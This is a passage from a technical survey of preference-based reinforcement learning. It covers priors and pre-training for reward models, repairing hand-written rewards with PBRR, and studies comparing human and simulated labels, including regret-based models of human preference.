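$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta_D R_w(\tau)\right)}{\sum_{\tau'}\exp\left(\beta_D R_w(\tau')\right)}$$

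where *R*<sub>*w*</sub>(τ) is the trajectory's return under those weights and β<sub>*D*</sub> is the demonstrator's rationality constant. Bayes' rule gives the learner a prior, and it then asks for comparisons to refine that prior.

Suppose the robot has three possible trajectories, A, B and C, and two equally likely rewards. The first reward gives them returns of 2, 0 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 2 and 0. With β<sub>*D*</sub> = 1, a demonstration of A has a probability of 0.79 under the first reward and 0.11 under the second, so the first becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the second. If a teacher with β = 1 then prefers B to A, the two rewards become equally likely again. With β<sub>*D*</sub> = 3, the demonstration makes the first reward about 400 times as likely as the second, and it takes three such labels to cancel it. A learner that assumes a more skilled demonstrator therefore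 needs more comparisons to correct a poor demonstration.

Labels from other tasks can also give the reward model a better start. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh train it on comparisons from a family of earlier tasks. They use meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that a few updates can adapt to any task in the family. They report a twentyfold reduction in the feedback needed for new Meta-world tasks. This figure excludes the labels for the earlier tasks, so the method saves labelling only if those labels already exist or the model is reused many times. The method also assumes that the new task resembles the earlier ones. If every earlier task involved touching an object, the starting reward may favour contact in a task where the robot arm should keep its distance.

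Muslimani and Taylor use recordings of poor behaviour, which are easier to obtain than expert demonstrations. Their method, SDP (sub-optimal data pre-training), assigns the lowest possible reward to every recorded step and trains the reward model to predict it before the teacher answers any query. Unlike the neutral constant that Verma and Kambhampati used, this minimum reward labels every step as bad, which is misleading when a failed attempt contains useful steps. If a robot carries a cup to the right shelf and then drops it, SDP gives the carrying the same low reward as the drop.

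### Representations learned without rewards

Recordings can be useful even when nobody knows whether the behaviour in them is good or bad. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to learn where different policies lead, before any labels arrive. In its offline method, FB-PbRL, one network turns each step into a list of numbers, *B*(*s*, *a*). Another network, *F*, takes a state, an action and a task vector *z*, and learns to make the product *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*B*(*s*′, *a*′) match how often the policy for task *z* will later reach *s*′ and take *a*′, with later visits discounted.

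If the true reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in *B*, the labels only have to determine *z*. The pre-training keeps those numbers roughly uncorrelated and on the same scale, so *z* can serve as the list of reward weights. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-z\cdot(\bar B(\sigma^1)-\bar B(\sigma^2))\right)}$$

where B̄ is the average representation of a segment's steps. For example, if the preferred segment has an average of (0.8, 0.1) and the other has (0.2, 0.5), the label moves *z* in the direction (0.6, −0.4). With *B* fixed, this loss has no misleading local minima, and *z* has only a few hundred entries. The learner also has a policy for the resulting *z* already, because in each state it can choose the action with the highest *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*z*.

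The table shows average returns for four tasks in each group, based on five runs and 2,000 pairs labelled by a simulated teacher. OPRL is an offline method that selects its queries from the dataset. In the fine-tuned version, the labels also adjust the representation.

| Robot | OPRL | FB-PbRL, fixed representation | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
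| PointMass | 337 | 69 | 571 |

The fixed representation helped a great deal on Walker but failed on PointMass, where a point has to reach one of four corners, apparently because its numbers did not describe the task's reward well enough. Fine-tuning fixed this for three corners, but the agent scored only 6 on the bottom-right corner, compared with 53 for OPRL. The recordings rarely visited that corner, so they provided little pre-training data for it.

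In another version, Yang and colleagues kept the pre-training but fitted a separate Bradley–Terry reward model. This version scored 714 on Quadruped, still more than OPRL, so the pre-training seems to help an ordinary reward model too. On the same robot, cutting the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered FB-PbRL's performance by only about a tenth. These results are all returns, so they do not show how closely the implied reward matched the true one.

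### Repairing a hand-written reward

A designer can often write a reward function that is roughly right but that an agent would exploit. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose, keeps this function and learns a correction *g* from comparisons:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

*Residual Reward Models* uses the same sum but fits the correction with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. PBRR adds two penalties. Let *g*(τ) be the discounted sum of the corrections over a trajectory τ, and τ⁺ the trajectory the teacher preferred:

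$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda_1\,\text{mean}_{\text{agree}}\left[g(\tau^1)^2 + g(\tau^2)^2\right] + \lambda_2\,\text{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\left[g(\tau^{+})^2\right]$$

The first penalty covers pairs that the written reward already ranks as the teacher does, and discourages changes to their rewards. The second covers the other pairs, and discourages raising the preferred trajectory's reward. For example, if the written reward gives a return of 10 to a trajectory that exploits it and 4 to a better one, the learner could make the teacher's choice 88 per cent likely by raising the better trajectory's return by 8 or lowering the other's by 8. Raising it incurs a penalty of 64λ₂, while lowering the other incurs none. The second penalty therefore suits written rewards that are too high for bad behaviour, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the usual cause of exploitation. Both penalties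 apply to whole trajectories, so they do not determine which steps to correct.

PBRR works in rounds with a reference policy, such as an older controller or one that imitates a few demonstrations. It does not select queries by uncertainty.

1. It trains a policy on the current reward.
2. It records *k* runs of this policy and *k* runs of the reference policy.
3. It asks the teacher to compare every run of one policy with every run of the other, which takes *k*² queries.
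4. It refits *g* to all the labels so far.

If the policy exploits a fault in the reward, its runs have high predicted returns but lose the comparisons, so the labels directly contradict the predictions where the reward is wrong. Each round used between 361 and 6,241 queries about whole runs or, in one task, thirds of runs.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with a noisy teacher. In the tomato gridworld, the written reward function also rewards the robot for standing at a sprinkler, which makes the plants look watered. In a traffic task, it rewards average speed, so self-driving cars block the on-ramp to keep the motorway clear. In a diabetes task, it prioritizes low costs over the patient's health, and in a pandemic task, it leaves out the political downsides of lockdowns.

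Over nine runs, PBRR did significantly better than every other method in at least one round on every task except traffic. No other method did significantly better than PBRR after the first round of queries. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and the approach of *Residual Reward Models*, both with queries chosen by ensemble disagreement. The residual approach failed in the tomato gridworld because the agent headed straight for the sprinkler. Its trajectories differed only in how many of the three plants on the way it visited, so the labels raised the reward in that area and the agent never explored the rest of the garden. PBRR's reference policy supplied trajectories that differed from these. A reference policy with random weights worked about as well, so the reference policy does not have to be good at the task.

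Removing the penalties and keeping only the cross-entropy loss, with the same queries, also made returns lower and less stable on all four tasks. The residual method with PBRR's loss and its own queries matched PBRR's efficiency only on traffic.

They also started PBRR from rewards that were wrong in other ways. In one version of the gridworld, the written reward penalised visits to three of the plants. PBRR still came close to the best possible return, but needed more labels. In traffic, they removed the reward for speed, the main measure of success, and one round of queries was enough to repair the result. But when they replaced the written reward in the gridworld with a random neural network, PBRR did not reach a near-optimal return. They conclude that without an informative starting reward, learning from scratch is probably better.

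In the traffic, diabetes and pandemic tasks, new policies trained from scratch on the repaired reward also performed close to the best level. This is better evidence of the reward's quality than the return of the agent that trained alongside it. In the diabetes task, however, performance fell when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, so the reward still contained faults that more thorough optimisation could expose.

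Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that total regret for a variant of PBRR grows with the square root of the number of rounds if returns are weighted sums of known features. This variant also explores behaviour whose reward is uncertain. The guarantee does not apply to the main experimental results because those experiments use a version without this exploration.

### How labels can overturn wrong knowledge

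The methods differ in what they need and in what they have improved so far.

| Method | Needs besides labels | What improved | Effect of labels if the knowledge is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIOR | networks that predict states and labels | reward match, on a small grid | compete with a lasting penalty |
| Hindsight PRIOR | a transformer that predicts states | return and success | compete with a lasting penalty |
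| REED | stored transitions | return, mostly in locomotion | can adjust the representation |
| Bayesian demonstrations | demonstrations and known features | the starting estimate of the weights | outweigh the demonstrations in time |
| Related tasks | labels from similar tasks | number of labels for a new task | can adjust the starting weights |
| SDP | recordings of poor behaviour | the reward model's starting point | correct the steps they cover |
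| FB-PbRL | a large, varied dataset | return | can adjust the representation, but not add missing behaviour |
| PBRR | a written reward and a reference policy | return | compete with a penalty that fades |

A Bayesian prior counts only once, however many labels arrive, but in PRIOR and Hindsight PRIOR each labelled pair adds its own attention penalty. If λ stays fixed, the penalty has the same weight relative to the labels after 10,000 queries as after 100. More labels therefore cannot remove a bias caused by misleading attention weights unless the learner also reduces λ. Evenly spread weights did little harm in the ablation of Hindsight PRIOR, but weights that emphasise the wrong steps could do more harm.

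PBRR divides its penalty weight of 10 by the number of pairs that the written reward ranks correctly, so the weight is 0.1 after 100 such pairs. The weight therefore falls most slowly when the written reward is wrong about most pairs, which is when that reward most needs correcting.

When the agent collects its own clips, a reward that outside knowledge sets too low is harder to correct than one it sets too high, because the agent avoids the behaviour and the teacher may never see it. SDP runs this risk when it marks useful steps as bad. PBRR needed extra labels when the written reward penalised three plants, which is consistent with this explanation because the penalty gave the agent a reason to avoid the plants. A reference policy or deliberate exploration can bring the missing behaviour back into the queries.

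## Do results with simulated comparisons hold for people?

Agents can learn from both human and simulated comparisons, but they often need more labels when the comparisons come from people, and there are few direct tests. Most experiments favour the learner because the simulated teacher chooses by comparing summed rewards, as the learner assumes people do. These experiments can show that the learner works when its assumption is true, but not whether people choose this way.

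The faulty teachers in *B-Pref* add noise, ties or a discount, but they still judge a clip only by the rewards inside it. A person may also consider what is likely to happen after the clip, for example that a car is about to hit a wall.

### Human and simulated labels in 2017

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared human and simulated labels on the same tasks. They gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and asked for several hundred to several thousand comparisons. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time.

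On the simulated robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, 5,500 simulated labels. The results were often comparable to those with 3,300 simulated labels, which is 40 per cent fewer.

If people's errors were random flips, these ratios would imply fairly low error rates. By the earlier rule of thumb, needing 1.67 times as many labels corresponds to an error rate of about 11 per cent, and needing twice as many to about 15 per cent.

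But mistakes may not be the main cause. Christiano and colleagues also suggest that contractors who labelled the same run were inconsistent with one another and worked at an uneven pace. If contractors answer many queries in a short time, most labels describe the narrow range of behaviour the agent shows at that point. A teacher who made no mistakes would still cause this problem by answering in bursts. In Qbert, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

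On two tasks, human labels worked better than simulated labels or the true reward. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the researchers asked contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped the agent learn. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. The advantage therefore seems to come from the instructions, which a simulated teacher could also have followed. In Enduro, where agents rarely overtake a car by chance, contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and their agent did better than one trained on the true reward.

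Since each human result comes from a single run, some of the differences between tasks may be chance.

### PEBBLE's human trials

Lee and colleagues also tested PEBBLE with human teachers, but served as the teachers themselves. They compared one-second clips and spent at most an hour on each experiment. With 50 queries, they taught a cart to swing a pole and a one-legged robot to do a backflip. With 200, they taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. They could also make the same robot wave a different leg or spin in the opposite direction, so the labels did control what it learned.

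These trials show that PEBBLE can learn behaviour for which nobody has written a reward function. Lee and colleagues did not test human and simulated labels on the same task, so it is unclear how the two compare. Ordinary users might also need more queries than these trainers, who knew how the algorithm worked.

In one trial, an agent trained on the benchmark reward for Walker achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg. Lee and colleagues used 200 human queries to teach it to walk on both. A simulated teacher based on the benchmark reward would not have corrected the one-legged walk, and the usual evaluation would have given it the maximum score.

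### Judging by regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by how far its behaviour falls short of the best available. They call this shortfall regret. (Earlier sections used the word for the return that a whole policy loses, but here it applies to one segment.)

Let *V*\*(*s*) be the expected return from state *s* under the best policy, and *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) the expected return from taking action *a* first and then following that policy. A segment's regret is

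$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The regret model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each segment's summed reward with its regret, with the sign reversed. If the environment involves no chance and rewards have no discount, the regret of a *k*-step segment simplifies to

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_k)\right]$$

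This is the best return available at the start, minus the reward collected and the best return still available at the end.

Suppose a delivery van is ten moves from its destination. It earns 50 points for arriving and loses 1 point for every move. It loses 1 more point for passing a roadblock on the direct road, but it would lose more by driving around it, so the best available return is 39. In clip A, the van drives three moves away from the destination. In clip B, it drives three moves towards the destination and passes the roadblock.

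| Clip | Summed reward | Best return from the end | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 36 | 33 | 6 |
| B | −4 | 43 | 39 | 0 |

With β = 1, the summed-reward model predicts that the teacher prefers A with probability 0.73. The regret model predicts that the teacher prefers B with probability 0.998. Most people would probably choose B.

The two models can also rank clips differently when outcomes depend on chance. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, but a clip in which the ticket wins has a high summed reward. The regret model still ranks that clip below one in which nobody buys a ticket. The models give the same ranking if both clips start in the same state, continue until the episode ends and involve no chance.

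The regret model assumes that the teacher can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely when the teacher isn't an expert. It also assumes that people prefer good decisions to lucky outcomes. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

### What regret-based labels can identify

Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based labels determine which policies are optimal, given unlimited labels on every pair of segments of some fixed length. Segments with zero regret contain only optimal actions and rank above all others, so the learner can identify the best actions in each state from the top-ranked segments. The proof holds for both noisy and errorless teachers.

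Errorless labels guarantee this if they are based on regret, but not if they are based on summed reward, as the earlier example of a gamble showed. Suppose a safe option pays 0, while a gamble pays either a prize or −10, with equal probability. The gamble is better if the prize is 11, and the safe option is better if the prize is 9. A teacher who compares sums gives the same answers in both cases, but one who judges by regret ranks both outcomes of the gamble above the safe option when the prize is 11 and below it when the prize is 9.

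Regret-based labels can be used to infer a discount factor or a constant added to the reward when either changes which policy is best, whereas labels based on summed rewards over single steps cannot.

However, regret-based labels can reveal less about the reward. Potential-based shaping does not change how much an action loses compared with the best one, so it leaves regret unchanged. In the earlier example of a robot that can be down or up, getting up and staying up are both optimal, so a teacher who judges by regret would be indifferent between them under both the true reward and the shaped one. Regret-based labels therefore cannot rule out that shaped reward, although labels based on summed reward could.

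### How people chose

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They taught each participant a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards in dollars, and asked for 40 to 50 comparisons. They removed participants who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which left 1,812 labels from 50 people.

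The average cross-entropy loss on held-out labels was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for always predicting 0.5. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the person's actual answer. The regret model therefore described the choices better, but neither model predicted them well. People's choices also depended on how much a clip improved the van's prospects, even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward.

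The researchers then learned rewards from these labels. With about 20 to 90 labels, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model, but both always did with about 180 or more. Some of the labels came from a second batch of pairs, collected only to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the summed-reward model had done worse than a random policy. In this small game, assuming summed reward mainly increased the number of labels needed. The learner was also given the relevant features of the game, an advantage that a deep reward model does not have.

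### Fitting regret-based labels as summed reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examined what the usual learner recovers if people actually judge by regret. The learner looks for a function of states and actions whose sum over each segment predicts the labels. With regret-based labels, the function that fits is the optimal advantage:

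$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. If the learner recovers it exactly, treating it as a reward does no harm, because the agent's total reward is at most 0 and reaches 0 only if the agent always takes a best action. The advantage is also a highly shaped reward, because the agent can identify the best action from the next step's reward alone. This may be one reason the usual methods work well with human labels. The Enduro result fits this explanation, since contractors rewarded progress before any car had been overtaken.

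Using an imperfect estimate of the advantage function as a reward can lead to bad behaviour. On a clear road in the van example, a move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a move away has an advantage of −2. Suppose the learner adds 1.1 to both, which leaves its predictions for segments of equal length unchanged. A move away followed by a move back then earns −0.9 + 1.1 = 0.2, so an agent that maximises the total without a discount would drive back and forth forever. An agent that took the highest-valued action in each state would still reach the destination, and Knox and colleagues recommend using the learned function this way.

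Confusing advantage with reward can also cause problems if someone reuses the learned function in a new environment, because the advantage depends on the best route through the training environment. For example, if a road closes, a function fitted to the old map may still favour driving towards it.

### Influencing people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer instead of changing the learner. They randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a group they steered towards summed reward or regret.

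The researchers tried three methods in the delivery game. In the first, they showed each clip's summed reward or regret next to it. In the second, they taught participants how to calculate these quantities and let them practise with feedback. In the third and simplest, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". Each group had about 40 people for the first method and nine or ten for the other two.

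The table shows how often the labels agreed with an error-free version of each model. In one version of the training experiment, participants learned the rule in the delivery game and then labelled clips from another game.

| Method | Summed reward, control | Summed reward, influenced | Regret, control | Regret, influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | 49% | 75% | 56% | 76% |
| Training, same game | 54% | 76% | 69% | 75% |
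| Training, different game | 60% | 86% | 73% | 73% |
| New question | 55% | 65% | 70% | 69% |

In all four control groups, people's preferences matched regret better than summed reward, which supports the 2022 finding. But the two studies shared several researchers and used similar games, so this is not independent confirmation.

Showing the figures had a large effect but requires knowing the true reward, so it would not work in practice. Training people to add up rewards raised agreement by 22 points in the same game and by 26 in the different one. Training in regret had a smaller effect in the same game and none in the different one. The researchers suspect fatigue, because participants found regret harder to work out and reported more difficulty concentrating. Changing the question raised agreement with summed reward by 10 points but did not raise agreement with regret.

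The effects of training and of the new question are less certain than the significance tests suggest, because the tests treat every label as a separate observation. In the training experiments, ten people supplied the nearly 500 labels in each group.

Better agreement with a model did not always lead to a better learned reward. Most interventions led to near-optimal policies more often than the control labels did. But when participants learned to add up rewards and then labelled clips from the same game, the learned rewards were worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to limits on what summed-reward labels can identify.

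One objection is that these methods change the preference they are meant to measure. If someone prefers the van to head for its destination but has learned to choose the higher score so far, the label no longer reflects their own judgement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the methods change only how people turn their reward function into an answer, not the reward function itself. In the experiments, the researchers knew what the reward function was meant to be because they had taught it to the participants. It would be hard to check whether training had changed a real user's goals.

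A survey after the training experiment partly supports the objection. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), participants' average agreement was 4.2 with the summed-reward rule and 6.3 with the regret rule. Training in summed reward therefore often led people to give answers they did not agree with.

However, there may be no neutral way to ask people for their preferences. Changing a single question shifted the answers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people changed their judgements when they believed a system would learn from them. Training people to follow a rule seems easier to defend when they accept it, as participants mostly did with the regret rule.

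### Which findings are most exposed

The results on query selection depend heavily on how well the teacher judges close pairs. Ensemble disagreement and entropy tend to select these pairs, and a person may have to guess at the answer, so the advantage of these rules on Quadruped could shrink or disappear with human teachers. Information gain may be less affected, since people in the earlier user study found its questions easier to answer. Queries drawn from recent behaviour may also force people to guess, because recent clips tend to look alike. PEBBLE's exploration phase might help more with human teachers than with simulated ones, since Lee and colleagues expect clips of random behaviour to be hard for people to judge.

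Which pairs count as close also depends on whether the teacher compares clips by summed reward or by regret. If one van drives two moves towards its destination on a clear road and another drives two moves away, both clips have a summed reward of −2, so an errorless simulated teacher that compares summed rewards would declare a tie. But the clips' regrets are 0 and 4, and a person would probably choose between them easily. The finding that ties helped PEBBLE may therefore not apply to the ties that people declare.

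People's errors may also depend on what a clip shows, as in Qbert. Such errors could get past the filters in RIME and TREND, as could the consistent mistakes of vision-language models. Labels based on regret can look like such errors to a learner that assumes people compare summed reward.

Results about priors may also not hold for people, for a related reason. In the delivery game, the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as coins and roadblocks, so a prior that favours simple rewards suits it well. Regret-based labels depend on the advantage function, which also varies with where the destination is and which roads lead there. A linear reward or a small tree that works with simulated labels may therefore be too simple to fit regret-based ones.

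Simulations rarely include differences between annotators, because a single program usually answers every query. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) simulated a crowd of trainers who marked single actions as right or wrong. The learner, which also received the environment's reward, estimated each trainer's reliability during training and asked about the actions it was most uncertain about. This sped up learning on most tasks.

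But these trainers all had the same standard for the right answer and differed only in how often they gave it. Real people may want different things, as the students who taught a robot to do backflips in the RIME experiment may have. If annotators disagree about the goal, their labels will conflict however carefully they answer. A learner that selects queries by uncertainty could then use many of its queries on pairs where more labels can't resolve the disagreement.
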